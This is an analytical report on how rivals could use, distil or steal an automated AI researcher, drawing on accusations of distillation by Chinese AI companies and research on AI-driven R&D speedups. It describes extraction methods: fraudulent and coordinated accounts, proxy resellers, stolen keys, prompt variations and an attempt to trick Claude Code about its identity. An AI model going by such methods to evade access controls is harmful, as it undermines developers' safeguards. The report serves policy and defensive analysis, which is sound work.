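# Using or distilling an automated AI researcher instead of stealing its weights

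## What an automated AI researcher is and how a rival could obtain its work

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does much or all of the work of AI research and development, with or without people directing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides this work into six phases, following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A system that did all of this well could help build its successor, which could then do the work even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it is a large part of why such a system would be so valuable to its owner.

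An automated AI researcher would also be worth a lot to a rival, whether a competing company or a foreign government. The obvious way to get it is to break in and copy the file that makes up the model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time the AI doubles the pace of the company's research. But developers also sell access to their models. A paying customer can use a model for AI research, or collect its answers and train an imitation on them. How much does guarding the file achieve if a rival can use or imitate the system?

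### Weights, APIs and outputs

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly to make the model better at its task. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and change it by training it further.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Developers now mostly hide this reasoning trace or return only a summary of it.

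Most customers use a model without having its weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model that stays on its developer's machines, and they get text back. This is called query access. One request and its response make up an exchange, the unit developers use to count large-scale copying. Outsiders don't have query access to some models, because a developer can use a model itself before offering it to them, or without ever offering it. This is usually called internal deployment.

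### How a teacher's answer becomes a training example

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out, leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is over competitors who distil another company's model in violation of its terms of service.

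*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The rival sends the teacher a set of prompts, collects the responses, and trains its own model, the student, on the resulting pairs. Suppose one prompt asks how many chip-hours a training run uses if it occupies 6 chips for 7 hours. The teacher replies that chip-hours are chips multiplied by hours, so the answer is 6 × 7 = 42. The rival stores the question with the reply, then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the reply more likely, given the question and the tokens before it. Training on example responses in this way is called supervised fine-tuning. One pair has almost no effect on the student, so the rival needs many. Jiang used 10,000 prompts in a small laboratory test.

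How much the student can learn depends partly on what the API returns. If the developer strips out the working, the rival receives only "42" and the student gets no example of how to reach it. If the API returns token probabilities as well as text, the rival might see, for example, that the teacher gave "42" a probability of 97% and "13" a probability of 2%. Answering "13" is a natural slip because it is the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. Its probability gives the student some information about which mistakes are nearly right, which the text alone does not contain.

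Rivals can also use a teacher without copying its answers word for word. Anthropic reported campaigns in which competitors had Claude grade responses against a rubric, and others in which operators generated tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The teacher can supply the tasks or the scores.

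For an automated researcher, the useful examples would presumably be whole sessions in which the teacher plans an experiment, writes the code, reads the error messages, and tries again.

### Three routes

A rival that wants an automated researcher's capabilities therefore has three options. It can steal the weights, use the model through an API, or distil the model into one of its own.

| Route | What the rival ends up holding | What it must supply itself | What the owner can see or stop |
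|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | The weights: a complete copy that it can run and change | Chips to run the copy, and more to retrain it; engineers who can operate it; data only if it wants to train further | Might detect the break-in; cannot watch or recall the copy afterwards |
| Use | The results of the work, such as code, plans and analyses, but no model | Chips for its own experiments; its own data and models; staff to set tasks and check results; money for access | Sees the requests and can refuse them, limit them or close the account; might not know who is really asking |
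| Distil | Its own student model, which imitates the teacher on whatever the training covered | A base model; chips to train and run the student; prompts; staff to run the training | Can see the collection of outputs and cut it off; cannot see or stop the training that follows |

Each route calls for a different defence. Weight security keeps the file from leaving the developer's systems. Access controls limit who may use a model, how much, and for what purpose. Output restrictions limit what the model returns. For example, the developer might hide the reasoning, have the model refuse certain requests, substitute a weaker model, or alter the text. Weight security does not directly block the second and third routes, but it still matters a great deal if those routes give a rival only a fraction of what theft would.

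Using and distilling overlap in practice. A company that pays for a model to debug its training code and keeps the transcripts has also collected training data. The model's owner might have trouble telling the two apart. Jiang says that a single distillation request is indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, is one that many honest customers might send. Anthropic says it recognized the copying from tens of thousands of variations on the prompt, which came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted the same narrow skill. Proxy services make this pattern harder to spot because they resell access through their own accounts, often to users whom the developer excludes, and can mix a distiller's requests with everyone else's.

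### Where the ideas come from

These methods predate automated AI researchers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They compressed a large model, or a group of models, into a smaller one that took less computing power to run, by training the small model on the large model's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could do something similar without permission. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), they queried commercial prediction services and built near-exact copies of simple models such as logistic regressions and decision trees, which are far easier to copy than a modern language model. Copying from language models became common in 2023, when projects such as Stanford's Alpaca trained small open models on the outputs of proprietary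 ones. APIs have also been proposed as a safety measure. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane suggested that developers offer a model through a controlled interface instead of releasing its weights, so that they could limit harmful uses and keep others from modifying it. Such an interface may not stop others from training imitations on the model's outputs.

### How far automated researchers have come

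No developer claims to have a full automated researcher yet. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep an experienced person busy for several days. Its target date for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or stop. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) produced. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

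OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November, in a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* subtitled "The jagged frontier". They count the tasks that agents finished on their own:

| Kind of task | Earlier unaided success | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the rise since March might also come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

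The interviews in the same update perhaps show more clearly than the percentages how well the word "researcher" fits. OpenAI's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, members of that team described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams for later training stages and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. Infobae relays complaints that the agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

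Even so, OpenAI's staff value these partial researchers highly. When OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a rival would gain substantially from using such a system well before anyone finishes a complete one.

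In September, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the share was 26% in August. It had been under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude assessed its own work.

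The share of research tasks that AI performs also doesn't show how much it speeds up the research. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks and the remaining tasks were always the slow ones, research might barely accelerate. Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*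 (2026).

That finding may already be out of date. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 11 weeks with its internal data and staff, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall best guess was a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 according to 80,000 Hours. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

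The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where one would expect AI to look best. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

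People who have read the same assessment disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks it already has. In the filing for its stock market listing, which she quotes, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said the exact amount is hard to state. The public evidence cannot settle the question, because the central estimate is almost exactly on the threshold and the range on either side is wide.

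The METR assessment contains redactions because Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would risk handing others a roadmap. So Anthropic regards its methods as valuable in themselves, and neither a copy of the weights nor a collection of outputs would directly reveal all of them. The acceleration also came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. A rival with an ordinary API account could not have queried any of them at the time.

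The same assessment found that most of the speedup came from people using AI as a research assistant, with only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon. Nearly all the evidence on using, copying or stealing an automated researcher therefore concerns a partly automated one, and conclusions about a fully automated one are extrapolations. It is unclear in which direction they are likely to be wrong. A rival using a system that needed no direction would not need the expert staff listed in the table above as a cost of the API route, so access would be more valuable. But the system's owner would also have more reason to keep it off the API.

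## Three views on whether rivals need to steal the weights

People who want to keep advanced AI from rivals disagree about what to protect first. Some would restrict access first, because they think rivals already get much of a model's value by using it and training on its outputs. Others would secure the weights first, because a thief gets the whole model and keeps it. A more sceptical group thinks both overrate copying, and that chips, data and a rival's own research mostly determine how well the rival does.

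Few of these people write specifically about automated AI researchers. They mostly discuss frontier models, the most capable at the time, and the Chinese companies that might copy them. Each argument therefore needs an extra step or two to apply to an automated researcher. This section reconstructs those steps, and some are weaker than the arguments they extend.

### The case for guarding access first

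In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that computing power is one part of staying ahead, "but increasingly reinforcement learning is critical. Distillation allows you to extract those capabilities."

Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because a model can fail many times for each success. If a model solves a hard debugging task once in 200 attempts, its developer has to pay for all 200 to get one success to reinforce. After enough training, the model might solve such tasks most of the time, and a rival could then get an example of the finished skill by paying for only one or two attempts.

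Klein was talking about current models. Extended to automated researchers, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. Much of a frontier model's value comes from reinforcement learning and other costly work that follows the initial training.
2. A rival can acquire a good part of that value by training on the model's outputs, for far less than the original cost.
3. Rivals can collect outputs without breaking into anything, and some already do so at scale.
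4. The skills of an automated researcher, such as writing code, using tools and carrying out long tasks, are ones that rivals can collect in the same way.
5. A rival can also have the system do research for it directly.

So a developer protects more by controlling access and outputs than by guarding the weights more closely.

The claims about automated researchers are reconstructions, but they have some support. Anthropic says the three campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (the planning a model does during a multi-step task). METR found that most of Anthropic's speedup came from people using AI as a research assistant, which paying customers can also do, at least with the models on sale.

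OpenAI made a similar complaint eleven days before Anthropic, in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (2026) quotes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. According to the letter, Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to a multi-stage process of generating synthetic data, cleaning it in bulk and training their models towards preferred answers. Google also reported attempts to copy its Gemini models and said that copying lets an attacker develop AI quickly and at much lower cost.

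Some in Washington worry mainly that distillation weakens US export controls on AI chips. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Chinese developers rely on distillation to get around those controls. A company that lacks chips can, in effect, benefit from the computing power an American developer has already used.

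*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), describes why closing a rival's API account may come too late. The student model keeps what it has learned from the teacher's outputs after its developer loses access. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, others can build on them too.

Someone can accept all this and still favour a remedy other than access controls. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) treats distillation as a serious leak that developers cannot stop on their own. It dismisses private defences as "triage", since operators replace banned accounts within hours and face almost no penalty. It recommends that the US government restrict exports to the three companies, then sanction the individuals and proxy services involved, and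 finally block the companies themselves if they don't stop.

The case is weakest on how much distillers gain. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not quantify them precisely, and Just Security concedes that they are hard to measure from outside. According to ASIS International's summary, a White House memo warned that distillers could release much cheaper products that seem to match the originals on some benchmarks. Such a product could still be poor at open-ended research that takes weeks.

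SCSP adds that benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering. Its chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. OpenAI says DeepSeek kept distilling OpenAI's models throughout 2025. If that is true, distillation did not stop the gap from growing again.

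The accusers also have an interest in the answer, because they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic has long supported chip export controls. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", so those advances don't prove that the controls have failed. It may well be right, but nobody outside the companies can check how much the advances depend on those capabilities.

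### The case for guarding the weights first

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because the results of a developer's heavy spending on data, algorithms and computing power end up in that one set of numbers. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" and says that whoever compromises them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A thief can run the copy without the owner's monitoring and train away any tendency to refuse requests.

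RAND was concerned with model theft in general. To reach the conclusion that weights are the main prize when the model is an automated researcher, one needs a comparison with the other routes:

1. Whoever holds the weights has everything the model can do, and can run and retrain it for as long as they have the chips.
2. An API customer has much less, because the owner meters the use, watches it and can end it.
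3. A student learns only some of what its teacher can do.
4. A developer might not offer its best model at all, and has more reason to hold it back once the model can speed up a competitor's research.

So theft is the only route that could hand over an automated researcher whole, and developers should secure the weights first.

The point about unreleased models is probably the strongest of these, because Anthropic's acceleration came from models that outsiders could not yet query. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, in The Cipher Brief, argues that protecting such models is a job for government as well as for their developers.

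Timing also matters to this camp. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He was concerned about the later weights of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His argument therefore applies to automated researchers more easily than most. RAND also called for investment to start immediately, because developers were on course to provide far less security than was needed.

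Participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that security at many AI companies was closer to that of a university or startup than to what their models' strategic value called for. They saw the theft of weights as a geopolitical risk as well as a corporate one.

"Weights first" simplifies these views. Aschenbrenner thought the urgent problem in 2024 was the theft of algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas behind future models, because laboratories were already developing those ideas. A year later, the *Security Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 split RAND's five security levels into two parallel scales, one for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027.

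RAND's later work supports a similar view. It estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so stolen ideas could save a rival years. RAND also points out that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival that steals the ideas still has to pay for the training, but one that steals the weights gets a finished system without necessarily learning how to build the next one.

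These two scales leave out distillation through sold outputs, which worries the access-first camp. A developer could reach the top of both scales and still sell the outputs that a rival uses for distillation. How much that omission matters depends on how much of the reinforcement learning a student model can pick up, which is what Klein says distillation extracts.

Stolen weights also lose value as newer models overtake them. An automated researcher might hold its value longer, since the thief could use it to develop its successor. But that would take a lot of chips, and a rival with that many might have less need to steal.

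### The case that chips, data and research matter more

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, answered Anthropic's accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects (2026). He agreed that the larger campaigns collected enough text to improve a model meaningfully, but he wouldn't call distillation a "crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies' models can do. The best models need reinforcement learning at scale, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power.

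Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren works at the AI developer Zyphra, which also distils. He says distilled data mostly helps a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. A company can instead pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as American developers do. Or it can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct answers and repeat, which takes more computing power. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model with no such examples. The process was less efficient and the result a bit odd, but it worked.

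Put together, and extended to cover theft, the argument is:

1. Progress at the frontier depends on reinforcement learning and experiments that a developer has to run itself.
2. Distillation makes that work easier to start, but rivals have substitutes.
3. The work takes large numbers of chips, so a rival with far fewer stays behind even if it copies well.
4. The same shortage limits what a thief can do with stolen weights.

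So blocking either distillation or theft changes less than people think, and limits on chips change more.

Beren and Klein both start from the fact that reinforcement learning now drives much of the progress. They draw opposite conclusions, but they are partly talking about different things. A student can imitate behaviour that the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning, which is what Klein means by extracting capabilities. But the student's developer doesn't get the training environments, scoring methods or engineering experience this way, and Beren thinks those are the real bottlenecks. Klein's point matters more if a rival wants to match last month's model on a particular set of tasks, while Beren's matters more if it wants to build the next model.

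Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate roughly how much chips matter. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, copying other companies' ideas, and training on their models' outputs (distillation). It finds distillation the most promising but guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. For example, if distillation let a rival get four times as much out of its chips, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

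Epoch AI thinks copying ideas helps less, because the leaders can copy too and keep advancing during the months a follower needs to train a new model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they have copied has not replaced their own research.

Data is the other resource in dispute. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* (Interconnected, 2026) draws on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories and concludes that independent ones distil because they lack good data. Laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. On this account an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, because China could build a data industry much more easily than advanced chipmaking machines. Beren is equally unworried about an end to distillation. But Interconnected also reports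 that one Chinese team tried local data vendors and found the quality poor, so replacing distilled data might take a while. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the large companies, of the biggest distillation campaign of all. If that is true, a shortage of data at independent laboratories can't be the whole explanation.

Extending these arguments to the theft of an automated researcher's weights is the least certain step. Lambert, Beren and Epoch AI are mainly arguing about distillation, whereas a rival that stole the weights would avoid the whole cost of training the model. A rival with a tenth of the owner's chips could run perhaps a tenth as many copies of the researcher, which might be very valuable to a company that had none.

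In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important overall and that the strongest model is often not even the best teacher. But he thinks it is probably very useful when a developer moves into a new domain where American laboratories are far ahead, and he gives a difficult physics benchmark as an example. Automated AI research could easily be another such domain. Although he dislikes the term "distillation attacks", he writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, 2026) that stopping people from tricking APIs into revealing more than they should is important for the American lead.

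Leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard, and in April 2026 it judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". METR's best guess in November was that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed. The larger this effect becomes, the harder it is to separate a rival's own research from its access to the model. A company that could buy, copy or steal an automated researcher would gain research capacity, and only the shortage of chips would still hold it back.

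### How the accused companies and China have replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published Anthropic's accusations. Reports conflict on whether Alibaba responded. Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) says Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* (2026) says Alibaba denied wrongdoing and that nobody has independently verified the claims. SCSP also mentions a denial from Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about chip supply.

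The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. It promised "countermeasures" if the United States used those accusations as a pretext to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg.

The fullest rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in the state-run Global Times. He says that distillation is a standard technique for compressing models, and that Chinese companies advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He thinks Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" and distract people from its own record. If he is right about the source of that progress, it would support those who think a rival's own research matters most. But he doesn't speak for any of the accused companies and gives no figures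 on what went into their models.

Anthropic can fairly be criticized for its own record. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. When Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, none of them replied before publication. Tom's Hardware also relays a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early training data. These facts bear on whether the American companies are entitled to complain about distillation, but they are little evidence of how much capability a student model gains from it.

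### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

- How much AI research can a rival get done by sending requests to a model it doesn't hold? If the answer is most of it, access is worth nearly as much as the weights. If experiments on the rival's own chips are the slow part, access helps much less.
- How much of the teacher's skill survives distillation? Klein expects a student to pick up much of what reinforcement learning gave the teacher. Lambert and Beren expect a useful start, followed by a lot of work. Research sessions that last for hours or days may transfer differently from short answers.
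- Do restrictions hold? Anthropic is investing in detection and in making its outputs less useful for training. Lambert thinks it almost impossible to restrict distillation fully, and Tom's Hardware reports that developers can simply buy chat logs from legitimate users. Access controls could protect very little even if access is where most of the value leaks.
- Can outsiders reach the best model at all? Lambert doubts that any leading developer will give up its API soon. Epoch AI thinks developers might reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, in which case a rival could distil only the weaker ones.
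- What does theft add to what a rival can already buy or imitate? The answer depends on how many chips the thief has, how quickly the stolen model goes out of date, and whether the thief can use it to build a better one.

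## How much AI research a rival can get done through an API

A rival with API access can use the model to do AI research without training on the transcripts. How much this helps depends on how much of the research the rival can do through the API, and on the rival's own chips, code and data.

### What the API supplies and what the rival must supply

Suppose a rival wants to know whether adding more code to its training data would make its next model better at mathematics. A program on the rival's side, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, sends the task and the relevant files to the AI researcher through the API. The AI researcher replies with a command, and the program runs it on the rival's machines and sends back the output. The AI researcher then chooses the next step. This loop might repeat hundreds of times in one task.

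At the start of a project, the API can suggest mixtures of data to try, summarise published papers and criticise a plan, but it is less clear how good its judgement is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. It also cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had done so 50% of the time. Anthropic has not opened Mythos Preview to the general public, so most rivals would have to use a weaker model. The rival also has to supply the question, a record of what it has already tried, and someone who can tell a promising suggestion from a merely plausible one.

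Agents are probably most useful for writing code, such as the scripts that sort the data, change the training program and test the result. By Anthropic's count, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint at Anthropic. A rival also needs reviewers, and it has to let the agent see its existing code.

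Then someone has to run the experiment, which here might mean training a dozen small models on different data mixtures and comparing them. An agent can launch the runs, watch for crashes and restart whatever fails, but an ordinary model API doesn't include chips for training, so the rival needs its own chips and data. Even repeating somebody else's work takes both. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results, given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A rival could use the same skill to check published ideas quickly, as far as its chips allow.

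When the runs finish, an agent can read the logs, plot the results and write them up. It is less reliable when something goes wrong for no obvious reason. In developers' own tests, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but rarely solved complex debugging problems. The rival's staff also have to judge whether a result from small models would hold in a much larger one, and whether to pay to find out.

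### What rivals have used Claude for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several Chinese companies that used Claude in their own model development. Alibaba's use was the closest to hiring an AI researcher. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks and gets scored) and its internal infrastructure for developing models, and to advance research on model architecture.

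Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, gave Claude many of the jobs that follow a model's initial training. Claude judged model outputs, scored and filtered training data, and wrote tasks, solutions and tests. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct programming environments from records of its users' coding sessions.

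In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development, including generating, analysing and refining code. They add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

Much of this work supported distillation. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had extracted from Claude, and SenseTime's pipeline processed Claude transcripts that the company had bought from data vendors. Alibaba's infrastructure and architecture work and MiniMax's software development look more like ordinary research work. Counting all of these companies would therefore overstate the evidence that rivals use frontier models as general researchers.

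The evidence is also one-sided, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Beijing has rejected the US agencies' claims. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much time the companies saved. The agencies say distillation leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" but give no figure, and that claim isn't about research assistance. If the reports are accurate, engineers with capable models of their own still thought Claude was worth the trouble of getting through fake accounts.

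### How much faster AI makes research

Better measurements exist for people who use AI openly. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. It began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

METR considers the results of the second round unreliable and probably too low, because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents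 at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

Other methods give much larger numbers. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code saved them. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain, because someone who saves 90% of the time on the tasks they give to AI isn't ten times as productive overall. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked mainly how much more value people created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, and it would have taken days by hand, they have saved those days only if they would have built it anyway.

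| Who and when | Method | Result with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programmers, early 2025 | Randomised experiment | Tasks took 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) | METR |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | Randomised experiment | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | METR |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | Randomised experiment | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | METR |
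| Seven METR staff, January 2026 | Estimate from transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with Claude Code | METR |
| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Self-report | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Cunningham and colleagues, citing METR |
| Anthropic staff, reported April 2026 | Self-report | About 4 times as productive | Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic |

Self-reports are the least reliable evidence. METR found in its early 2025 experiment that people's estimates of their own speedup can be quite wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

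Even if a figure for staff productivity is accurate, research progress might not have sped up by the same amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. It adds that the most informative records, such as internal productivity data and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories. METR's later assessment of Anthropic did use internal data, and METR's best guess was that overall progress had doubled in speed.

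It is unclear whether an outsider would gain as much, because none of these groups closely resembles a rival AI company. METR's programmers worked on open-source software and did not usually have to wait for large training runs. Anthropic's researchers do frontier AI research, but they have unreleased models and far more chips than most rivals. A rival using fake accounts would also lose time to bans and might hesitate to put its best ideas into prompts.

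On the other hand, a company that is behind has some easier problems. It often knows that a method works because somebody else has already used it, and agents do well when there is a clear target. It would be surprising if an outsider sped up more than Anthropic has, so a doubling of research speed is perhaps a reasonable guess at the upper end for today's models, though nobody has measured an outsider's speedup. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes asking staff at AI companies about their speedup on each kind of task, including experiment design, debugging and data analysis. The answers would help separate the gains an outsider could buy from those that depend on an AI company's chips.

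### What a thousand agents would cost

A rival could try to make up for a modest gain per person by running a great many agents. For example, at $20 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 4.32 million tokens a day and cost about $86 a day.

| Agents running all year | Cost of output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | About $32,000 |
| 1,000 | About $32 million |
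| 30,000 | About $0.95 billion |

The largest number comes from Anthropic, whose most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

These costs leave out input tokens, which could add a lot because an agent rereads files and its own earlier steps. If it read ten tokens for every one it wrote, at a tenth of the price per token, the bill would double. But agents write nothing while they wait for tests and training runs, which would lower the bill. And some rivals don't pay the list price. The US agencies describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen API keys.

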